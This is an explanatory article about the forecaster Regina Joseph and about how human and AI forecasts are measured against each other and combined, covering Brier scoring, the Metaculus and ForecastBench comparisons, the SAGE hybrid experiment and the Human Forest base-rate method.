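# Regina Joseph on AI and geopolitical forecasting

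## Who Regina Joseph is and how forecasts are scored

Regina Joseph is an American geopolitical forecaster, trainer and researcher. Geopolitical forecasters give numerical probabilities that political, military and economic events will happen by a stated date. Joseph earned the title of superforecaster in a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, and has since taught forecasting to diplomats, marines and university students.

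Joseph believes that people and artificial intelligence (AI) should forecast together, and that only measurement can show which does a given job better. In a podcast interview, The Futurists' *Super Forecasting* (2023), she called the idea that machine intelligence will always outperform human intelligence "monolithic", and said that people cannot find their own advantages without setting benchmarks. She had already argued in a 2015 essay, *Modernizing Analytical Training for the 21st Century*, that a growing dependence on algorithms is a reason to put human analysts at the centre of risk forecasting. She made both statements before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

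### Career

Joseph came to forecasting from media and technology. She founded a digital magazine, Blender, in 1994 and later held senior posts at Sony and Liberty Global, according to NECE's *Regina Joseph*, a biography from a European network for citizenship education. By the time she joined the tournament, she was already making geopolitical predictions for a living, building a futures division at the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague. SOIF's *Regina Joseph*, a biography of about 2016 from the School of International Futures, adds that she was a senior consultant to the researchers of the Good Judgment Project, the team she forecast for. She therefore reports that team's results as an insider.

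She runs two consultancies. Sibylink, with offices in The Hague and New York, offers foresight training and forecasting tournaments. Joseph devised one tournament for the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and, in November 2016, launched another across several Dutch government agencies. She also co-founded Pytho, a research and software firm in New York, where she works with Pavel Atanasov. The US National Science Foundation funded one of Pytho's projects, Human Forest, a study of forecasting in drug trials. She and Atanasov also belong to the large group behind SAGE, an experiment in hybrid forecasting, in which people see machine forecasts, software combines human and machine forecasts, or both. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

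Joseph opened a Futures Lab at New York University's Center for Global Affairs in 2015 and developed courses in "cognitive computing" for students who were not computer scientists. This was IBM's term for systems such as Watson that answer questions asked in ordinary language by searching large bodies of text. Joseph used Watson to build applications for geopolitics and security, which SOIF describes as the first of their kind, though it gives no scores for them. NECE places her university teaching before 2014, but according to the author's note to the 2015 essay, she was on the faculty and about to open the lab. The note is better evidence because it was written at the time. In 2022, according to NECE, she designed a system for training the thinking of users of INFER, a US government forecasting platform, together with a pilot.

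### The IARPA tournament

The tournament grew out of doubts about experts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces these doubts to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock later scored thousands of forecasts by experts and generalists, and concluded in his book *Expert Political Judgment* that open-minded generalists could do better than specialists.

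His book caught the interest of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which funds risky experiments intended to keep the United States from being surprised. Joseph told The Futurists that people were asking why the intelligence agencies had not foreseen the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of 11 September 2001. IARPA responded with a research programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), teams competed to find the best ways of eliciting, aggregating (combining several forecasts of one question into a single probability) and representing probability judgments about geopolitical events. Each team had its own forecasters and its own method of combining their answers. Joseph said in 2015 that there were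 originally five teams, but in the later interview she said four.

A scored tournament needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. For example, one question in IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, for which SAGE was built, was about the price of gasoline in the Nairobi market in November 2019. Its text included the name of the database that would determine the answer and the hours of the week when officials would check it. Joseph stresses the importance of the date. She observed that a pundit who predicts a recession without giving a date will be right eventually, and that a forecast that comes true 15 years late is useless.

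The Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania led it with Don Moore at the University of California, Berkeley. Robert de Neufville, who forecast for the project, told the podcast Policy Prompt that Tetlock and Mellers identified the consistently good forecasters and called them superforecasters. The word generally means someone whose forecasts were consistently among the most accurate in a scored tournament. It is also a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses "expert forecasters" instead because its author learned of the trademark.

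Joseph wrote that the project's forecasters, using only public sources, were more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. This result drew the most attention, and press reports put the margin at about 30 per cent for the top forecasters. Most superforecasters did not already do such work for a living, but Joseph and a few others did, and she has pointed this out to correct some popular accounts that inflated the result into a general victory of amateurs over professionals. She said the superforecasters shared a liking for numbers and scored highly on tests of numeracy and of spotting patterns in number series.

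The project's other findings are more useful for improving an ordinary group of analysts. Joseph summarized them as "train, team and track".

Training taught people to recognise their own biases, to notice the gap between what they knew and what they thought they knew, and to state probabilities in fine steps. It improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, which is why Joseph treats forecasting as a skill that people can learn. Part of the gain comes from using numbers. "Likely" means different things to different readers, and she estimates that forecasters who use words instead of numbers lose about 20 per cent in accuracy.

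Teaming put the best forecasters together. Joseph's condition is that each member write down an estimate alone before any discussion starts. Benjamin and colleagues note that pooling works because independent errors cancel out. Errors are no longer independent once everyone has heard the most senior person in the room.

The project tracked forecasters by scoring each one over time. It needed these scores to decide whom to promote to the top teams and to tell whether the training had worked.

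### Base rates

Joseph starts a forecast from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The set of past cases she counts from is called the reference class. She turns to the particulars of the case only after that, a habit she credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most people, she says, begin with a gut feeling and then look for evidence to support it.

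The main difficulty with this procedure is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to count. In an invented example, two forecasters estimate whether a new ceasefire will last six months. The first finds 40 broadly similar ceasefires, of which 26 lasted that long, and so starts at 65 per cent. The second objects that these two armies have already broken one truce, and counts only the 12 cases with that history. Five of those lasted, which gives 42 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and there is no formula for deciding which reference class is right.

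In the interview, Joseph used the example of whether Facebook would sell ten million virtual-reality headsets by Christmas 2021. She and Atanasov have a "rule of ten" for such questions, which is to gather ten units of earlier history, such as ten years of sales, and look for a pattern. One of the hosts put the 2020 figure at about 5.5 million headsets, so anyone leaning towards yes needed reasons to expect nearly double that number. Joseph said the forecaster then makes small adjustments for whatever is different this time, such as the price of the new headset or how quickly buyers took up comparable devices. She regards finding the base rate, presenting it to the user, and moving away from it by the right amount as all critical to accuracy.

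### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. It also means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The last column of this table shows this, giving the average score over many events that each have a true probability of 80 per cent.

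| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

When an event happens four times in five, a forecaster who reports 80 per cent gets the best average score. One who exaggerates to 100 per cent gets a perfect score each time the event happens, but a worse average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

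Published scores are not always directly comparable, because two scales are in use. Benjamin and colleagues add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the simpler formula. The 0.04 and 0.64 above become 0.08 and 1.28, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. A low average may only mean that the questions were easy, so a fair comparison has people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The SAGE researchers also averaged each score over all the days a question stayed open, so a late correction only partly makes up for earlier errors.

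Joseph has offered one of her own misses as a lesson. Before the 2016 US presidential election, she could not imagine Donald Trump winning, which she blames on her outlook as a native New Yorker. She raised her estimate of his chances after the FBI returned to its investigation of Hillary Clinton, but not by enough to earn a good score. A single hit or miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so she wants people who call themselves futurists to show their Brier scores year by year. Her own biographies only partly meet this standard. NECE credits her with a certified record of accuracy but gives no figures.

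### Her statements on AI, by date

Joseph's public statements on AI are few, and some survive only as an announcement.

- 2015, essay. The International Relations and Security Network at ETH Zurich published *Modernizing Analytical Training for the 21st Century*. Most of it concerns the training of intelligence analysts. Near the end Joseph turned to AI, and wrote that machine learning and language processing were advancing quickly but had not yet become a usable, widely distributed tool for analysts.
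- 2021 or earlier, podcast. In CSIS's *Geopolitical Forecasting*, an episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, she discussed the forecasting of wars and elections and its connection to AI. The episode page has neither a date nor a transcript, but it lists Beverly Kirk, who left in a December after five years as host, according to CSIS's *Beverly's Farewell*. A different host presents the interviews in CSIS's *SWSP Podcast Transcripts*, which begin in April 2022 and do not include Joseph's. December 2021 is therefore the latest likely date.
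- Late 2021, interview. The transcript page of The Futurists has a date stamp of September 2023, but the conversation is about two years older. Joseph spoke of the evacuation of Afghanistan as recent and of the pandemic as having struck "last year", and Christmas 2021 still lay ahead. This is her fullest account of forecasting with machines.
- February 2023, research paper. The SAGE paper, which came out in 2024, bears this earlier date and has Joseph among its many authors. It covers an experiment of 2019 with time-series models, statistical methods that project a series of past figures forward.
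- 2023, conference. European Forum Alpbach's *Regina Joseph* places her on that year's schedule in Austria and lists human-machine interaction among her research subjects. It gives no title or text for her session.
- 2022 or later, speaker's biography. NECE gives no date or topic for her appearance, though the biography mentions work she finished in 2022.

As of December 2026, no text or recording could be traced in which Joseph discusses large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can read, reason and write in ordinary language. Her demand for measurement does not depend on the kind of machine, so a reader can fairly apply it to LLMs. Her remark about the tools that analysts lacked describes only 2015. Her current view of LLMs as forecasters is unknown, and it would be unsafe to infer it from her older statements because the machines have changed so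 much. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters statistically level with the ten best forecasting bots, which are LLMs with search tools and instructions that forecast without human help. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points a question. De Neufville, her fellow superforecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best LLMs could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they had come close.

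## What people and machines each do better

### The case for measuring

Joseph told The Futurists in an interview that she wants benchmarks because decision-making is becoming a mixture of human and machine intelligence, and somebody has to work out which tasks to give to each. People's own impressions are a poor guide because, she said, everybody thinks they are good at forecasting until someone tests them.

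This argument supports the claim that any comparison of people with machines must be empirical, but it does not show that people will keep some advantage. Joseph took that for granted. She asked where the human advantages are without asking whether there are any, and she did not name one. Measurement could prove her wrong by showing that machines do better on every kind of question, though the comparison would still have been worth making. Her objection to the idea that machines always do better is modest, however, because a single kind of question on which people do better would justify it.

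### A forecast step by step

Joseph uses the example of Facebook's headset sales to divide a forecast into steps, and a machine may be good at one step and poor at another. The first step is to write the question, which Joseph did by adding a deadline to a remark by one of the hosts.

She calls writing a good question a form of "meta forecasting", because the writer must foresee what will still matter a year or more later. The question she improvised in conversation would need more work before anyone could score it, because it doesn't specify whether sales before 2021 count or whose figures decide the answer. Software can already use templates to write simple questions in bulk, but templates don't help determine what a foreign ministry needs to know. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, uses templates to turn economic, financial and conflict statistics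 into questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026.

The next step is to find the base rate. The host's figure of 5.5 million headsets for 2020 may have covered the whole industry, in which case Facebook sold fewer and reaching ten million would have required an even larger increase. Machines are good at looking up such figures. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's software read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel.

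The next step, adjusting for price and similar products, seems to need judgment, and de Neufville used to think this gave people a lasting edge. He now suspects that human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do, and that a fast machine can do that analysis. He also says AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

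Instructions for bots already cover some of the same points. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own bots on a standard prompt, printed in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Before giving a probability, the bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

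The last step is to update the forecast as news arrives. A machine can check the news all day, but contests rarely reward this. Metaculus does not require updating in its regular bot tournaments, so their results don't measure whether people or machines update their forecasts better.

### The 2016 election

Joseph misjudged the 2016 US election partly because she failed to adjust her view. About three weeks before the FBI's announcement about Hillary Clinton, a senior political adviser told Joseph that, as a New Yorker, she must know Clinton would win, and she agreed. He was relying on her local knowledge, while she was assuming that the rest of the country saw Donald Trump as New York did, so their agreement added no information.

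Some statistical models made the same mistake with more confidence. Three weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, Joseph and Atanasov compared forecasts of the result in The Monkey Cage, the Washington Post's politics blog. Their article, *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016), is still online at Good Authority. It covers two models that combined opinion polls (the Huffington Post's and Daily Kos's), the prediction market Hypermind, and PredictWise, which combined several markets. It also covers a crowd of lay forecasters from Good Judgment Open, The Monkey Cage's partner in the exercise.

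The crowds did best, but all the forecasts were poor. On the last day of the campaign, Good Judgment had a Brier score of 0.56 and Hypermind 0.61, where 1 is the worst possible score. PredictWise, Daily Kos and the Huffington Post followed in that order. A score of 0.56 corresponds to giving Clinton a 75 per cent chance, while giving her an even chance would have scored 0.25. The Huffington Post's model did best in Arizona and Iowa, both of which Trump won, so Joseph and Atanasov concluded that its main fault was overconfidence rather than a bias towards Democrats.

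The crowds' victory over the models depends on which models were included. FiveThirtyEight, the New York Times and the Princeton Election Consortium did not provide state-by-state forecasts when asked, so the comparison left them out. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) ranked FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts best and the Huffington Post's and Daily Kos's worst. FiveThirtyEight's final national forecast gave Clinton a chance of about 71 per cent, for a Brier score of 0.51. Adding this model would have put a machine ahead of both crowds. Joseph and Atanasov warned that the pattern might not persist, and disclosed that they had both belonged to the Good Judgment Project.

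### Professionals against bots

Older arguments for keeping people in charge of geopolitical forecasting rest on the nature of the subject. Barbara Mellers, John McCoy and Philip Tetlock argued that it suits algorithms poorly because much of the evidence is hard to quantify and the right reference class is hard to find. The difficulty of quantifying evidence mostly affects statistical models, which need numerical input, but LLMs can read a communiqué or a court ruling directly. Choosing a reference class is still difficult for both people and machines.

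Metaculus has tested professionals against bots on identical questions since 2024. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals with strong records on the platform answered 99 questions drawn at random from those set for the bots. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 could not affect which bots were chosen. It then combined each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

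The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave 80 per cent to something that happened, a deficit of 20 points means that the bots gave it about 65.5 per cent, and a deficit of 0.26 points means that they gave it 79.8 per cent. Wilson lists the results of all six comparisons.

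| Round | Professionals' average lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 people were still much better forecasters than machines, but a year later that result was badly misleading. This is good evidence for Joseph's demand for measurement, but it also means that the measurements soon go out of date.

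Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer round, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. This does not prove that the teams are equal. In the spring round, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots, so a modest difference in either direction was possible.

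People do better in the individual rankings. In the summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. With 274 bots competing, a few should have placed near the top by luck alone, so the professionals' top four finishes suggest that the best people may still have an edge. That edge is shrinking, since nine of the ten had beaten every bot in the spring.

In the spring results, the bots led by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, such as the average price of gasoline in April, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice. This fits the idea that machines are best at working from data, but there were only 27 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight. The questions also covered many subjects besides geopolitics, including Tesla's deliveries and global temperatures.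 The contests therefore weaken the general case against machines but do not settle the argument about geopolitics.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots, has more geopolitical questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the Nepali elections and a possible US attack on Iran as examples. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, de Neufville found bots in five of the top ten places, including first. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the cup.

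A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. The AI systems that did well were also specialised. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, an LLM with a standard prompt and a news search, came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but ranked in the lower half of the 54 that answered more than three-quarters of the questions. An organisation that puts its questions to a chatbot is unlikely to match the winners' accuracy.

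### ForecastBench and Good Judgment's objection

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were too, but their lower p-values (0.14 to 0.16) make the case for parity weaker.

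The benchmark's "dataset" questions come from the templates described above. Its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so apart from one anonymous entry. The institute considers this significant because market questions depend less on looking up data.

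On the scale Harford describes, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 50. In the autumn of 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and LLMs without special tuning just over 61, all closer to 50 than to 100.

Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Joseph's old team, disputes the comparison. Warren Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters answered their questions two years ago and that the newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

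Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also raises the problem of forecasters copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows them for market questions. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment.

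Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells human forecasts, owns the superforecaster trademark and is building its own AI forecasting tools. Its objection about the questions is still sound, because the institute confirms that there is no overlap. Its evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they put the probability at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s. That difference adds very little accuracy, because a forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens.

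The main objection does not apply to the Metaculus contests, because professionals and bots answered the same questions with the same deadline and scoring, and the professionals could discuss and revise their forecasts. Entrants in the Metaculus Cup also all get the same questions, though they are self-selected. Hatch replies that Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who are certified only after at least 100 questions and work in teams. He is right that they don't hold that title, but any difference in accuracy between the two groups would have to be measured separately. Good Judgment's point that Metaculus uses only short-term questions is more serious, because a result on events a few months away may not hold for events several years away.

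### What the scores leave out

In all these contests, forecasters estimate how likely an event is. Governments more often need to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A proper benchmark for conditional forecasts was still months away.

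Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. Alexander imagines that a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues after the election. A forecaster would be right to think a bad economy more likely if the Democrats win, even though their victory would not cause it. Nobody can rerun an election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ.

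Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and machine, have underestimated the progress of AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so.

Accuracy scores also leave out what people gain from making a forecast themselves. Harford compares relying on a machine's forecast to having an LLM write an essay, where the result may be excellent but the user has skipped the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

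The contests test the choice of question less than any other part of Joseph's method, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone competes. Hatch calls this choice "often half the battle" in geopolitics, where a precise answer to the wrong question is useless. De Neufville makes a related complaint that decision-makers rarely know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change that. He expects AI to help, because it can explore many alternatives more cheaply than a panel of human forecasters could. In a fair test, people and machines would each propose questions for a real decision, and the officials who made it would then report which answers they had used.

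## Combining human and machine forecasts

### Joseph's case for hybrids

An organisation can use both human and machine forecasts rather than choosing between them. Joseph told The Futurists that the need to "hybridize" decision making with machine intelligence could affect safety, security and knowledge. She said such efforts had already gone wrong in some cases, but she named none. She thinks the hard part is teaching people a sound process and an appreciation of nuance.

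Joseph expects machines to share in decisions, which is a prediction about institutions. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that a hybrid forecasts better than a machine alone, because a ministry could simply accept the machine's forecast. The ministry might still want an official to be accountable for the decision, but that reason for involving people is separate from accuracy. Combining people and machines improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes and the process lets each correct the other.

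Benjamin and colleagues, including Joseph, describe how statistical models and people make different mistakes. Statistical models treat data consistently and avoid errors such as assigning mathematically inconsistent probabilities to a set of answers, but they do badly on rare events and when circumstances change. People can use evidence that isn't in a table, but too many questions at once overwhelm them. The contrast with people is weaker for LLMs, which can read ordinary text.

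### When an average beats both forecasters

The simplest hybrid is an average of the human and machine forecasts. In the examples below, a person and a machine each forecast two events, both of which happen. The scores are Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Person's forecasts | Machine's forecasts | Person's score | Machine's score | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50% | 50%, 90% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
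| 50%, 50% | 90%, 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 80% | 90%, 60% | 0.145 | 0.085 | 0.09 |

In the top row, the person and the machine are each nearly right about a different event and undecided about the other. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 per cent for both events, which is more accurate than either forecast alone. In the middle row, the average is also 70 per cent for both, but it is much less accurate than the machine's forecast alone because including the person's forecast only dilutes a good one.

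A formula covers all three rows. If H is the person's Brier score, M is the machine's, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, then the average forecast scores

(H + M)/2 − D/4.

An average therefore never does worse than the midpoint of the two scores, and disagreement between the forecasters improves its score. It beats the better forecaster only if the gap between H and M is smaller than D/2. D is 0.16 in both the top and middle rows, so the gap must be below 0.08. The gap is zero in the top row and 0.24 in the middle row.

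The bottom row is closer to what an organisation is likely to face. The person is worse overall but knows something about the second event that the machine's forecast doesn't reflect. An equal average of the two scores 0.09, slightly worse than the machine's 0.085. Giving the person a quarter of the weight produces forecasts of 80 and 65 per cent and improves the score to about 0.081. A weaker forecaster can therefore still be useful, but only with the right weight, and an organisation needs a record of past scores to set it.

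### When to show people the machine's forecast

Joseph's rule is that people should estimate alone before they confer, which preserves the disagreement that averaging depends on. She wants to prevent groupthink and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. Her reason is also personal, because she is often the only woman in the room and says that people form perceptions of her before she speaks.

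In the interview she applied the rule to colleagues, but a machine's forecast can anchor people too. Suppose an analyst would have said 50 per cent, but settles on 70 after seeing a machine forecast of 90. Averaging the analyst's answer with the machine's gives 80 per cent. The machine's forecast effectively has three-quarters of the weight in that average, because it also influenced the analyst's answer. If the machine is wrong, the analyst's answer corrects much less of the error than an independent one would have.

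The rule therefore implies that analysts should record their own estimate before seeing the machine's forecast, then revise it if they wish. Keeping both the original and revised estimates would also let an organisation measure whether the revisions help.

Joseph's own projects handle this differently. Her patented system, described below, can collect a preliminary estimate before the user starts work on the base rate, though an administrator can turn that step off. SAGE showed the machine's forecast above the sliders where users entered their own. Its designers wanted users to anchor on an objective benchmark to reduce wild guesses, but they recognised the risk that people who trust a model too much may stop contributing what they know.

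### SAGE

The University of Southern California led SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) for IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, against teams led by HRL Laboratories and BBN Technologies, according to USC Viterbi's *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems* (2017).

SAGE's forecasts came mostly from time-series models, and none came from LLMs. The models included ARIMA, which extrapolates from recent values and recent errors, and exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the latest ones the most weight. Software matched each question to a data series, such as past exchange rates, ran the model, and converted the projection into a probability for each possible answer. The best-performing model averaged ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and it clearly beat a neural network. SAGE used BERT, an early language model, only to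 recommend questions to users.

These methods need a suitable series, and only about 45 per cent of the questions had one. The team built other models for events such as elections and leaders' resignations, but these either covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

The experiment ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. Its 1,085 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly divided SAGE's 547 participants into three groups. IARPA's evaluation team ran the human-only comparison with the other 538 on a separate platform.

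The table gives each group's results, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and zero is roughly average. The last column gives the score that the best quarter of results equalled or beat.

| What the group saw | Users | Average score | Cut-off for the best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or machine forecasts (human-only comparison) | 538 | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.472 |
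| Charts and ARIMA forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Charts and forecasts that users could adjust | 199 | 0.002 | −0.508 |

On average, the people who saw no machine forecasts did best. The machine forecasts did help the top performers, and Benjamin and colleagues concluded that such forecasts benefit skilled forecasters but not average ones. But the group that saw ARIMA forecasts had the widest spread of scores, so its worst results were also unusually bad. The adjustable version was meant to overcome people's reluctance to trust algorithms, but users rarely adjusted it.

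Training had a clearer effect. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of users about half an hour of cartoon lessons on probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The other users read popular articles about forecasting. The trained users then forecast more accurately than the others, by 0.56 of a standard deviation, which supports Joseph's view that people can learn to work with machines.

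#### How SAGE combined the forecasts

SAGE kept only the most recent 40 per cent of the human forecasts on each question and gave the newer ones more weight. It also favoured people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with sources and figures. It then adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence.

In the best-performing version, a machine forecast had the same weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with a data series, and four on other questions. The machine therefore had more influence when fewer people made forecasts. On a data question, it would have one-sixth of the total weight alongside 40 average forecasters and two-thirds alongside four.

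SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.3398 for the best human-only method. The improvement is about 10 per cent, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small.

Little of this small gain came directly from the machine forecasts. SAGE's best method pooled forecasts from its own users and the comparison group, so it drew on about twice as many people. The team reran the data to find the source of the advantage. Applying SAGE's way of combining human forecasts to the comparison group alone accounted for 31 per cent of it. Adding SAGE's own users brought the figure to 97 per cent, and adding the machine forecasts directly supplied the last 3 per cent. About two-thirds of SAGE's users had access to machine forecasts, so the increase from adding those users combines the benefit of seeing a model's forecast with the benefit of a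 larger crowd.

A separate analysis covered only the questions for which the strongest model was available. Combined forecasts from people who could see a model were 6 per cent better than those from people who could not. Adding the model's forecast to the average improved it by another 2 to 3 per cent. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment better supports the idea that people and machines err differently. On the 153 questions that the main models covered, the models beat the average person and came close to the best combination of human forecasts. Yet the models and the combined human forecasts did well and badly on different questions. The correlation between the best model's scores and those of the combined human forecasts was only 0.3.

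SAGE's researchers also tried to measure which tasks suit people and which suit machines, as Joseph recommends. They found no clear pattern in the types of question or data on which either did better. Late in the experiment, a program trained on the results could identify forecasts likely to be bad only slightly better than chance. Averaging has the advantage that no one needs to know in advance which forecaster to trust.

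The researchers considered the saving in labour more important than the gain in accuracy. When they deleted human forecasts at random to simulate a shortage of forecasters, the combined forecast lost less accuracy if it included machine forecasts. In another simulation they dropped the weakest forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. They used only 38 per cent of the human forecasts, and the Brier score improved from 0.397 to 0.375.

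SAGE officially compared a human-machine hybrid with people alone, so the comparison supports adding machines to a human team. Joseph's case against full automation is a separate claim. In 2019 full automation was hardly an option because the models produced no useful forecasts on more than half the questions, whereas LLMs can attempt all of them.

### Human Forest

SAGE combined finished human and machine forecasts. Human Forest, Joseph's project with Pavel Atanasov, divides the work within each forecast. People choose the reference class, and software counts the cases in it.

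Patent Leaderboard lists Joseph and Atanasov as the inventors of the US patent on the method, *Systems and methods for multi-source reference class identification, base rate calculation* (2023). A user starts with a question, such as whether a drug will move from the second phase of testing to the third. The user then uses a menu to pick features that seem relevant, and the software searches a database of past cases for matches. Each added feature narrows the class, and the screen shows how many cases remain. Users can also build a class by picking individual cases.

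The software hides the outcomes of those cases until the user has finished choosing the class. Otherwise a user who expected the drug to succeed could keep changing the class until the base rate matched that expectation. The software then calculates how often cases in the class succeeded. For questions with a deadline, it can use survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an event will have happened by a given time. The user adjusts the result for anything the database lacks, and can explain why.

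Finally, Human Forest combines the answers of several users who have worked separately, so the forecast does not depend on a single choice of reference class. In the earlier ceasefire example, a simple average of 65 and 42 per cent would give about 53 per cent. Averaging cannot help, however, if every user overlooks the same feature or the database leaves it out.

Human Forest is named after the random forest, a machine-learning method that sorts past cases with many branching sets of rules, called decision trees, and averages the results. In Human Forest, people's knowledge replaces the automatically generated rules. The patent covers the whole process, including the separate choice of classes, the automatic searches, the adjustments and the combination of answers, but it is not evidence that the process forecasts well.

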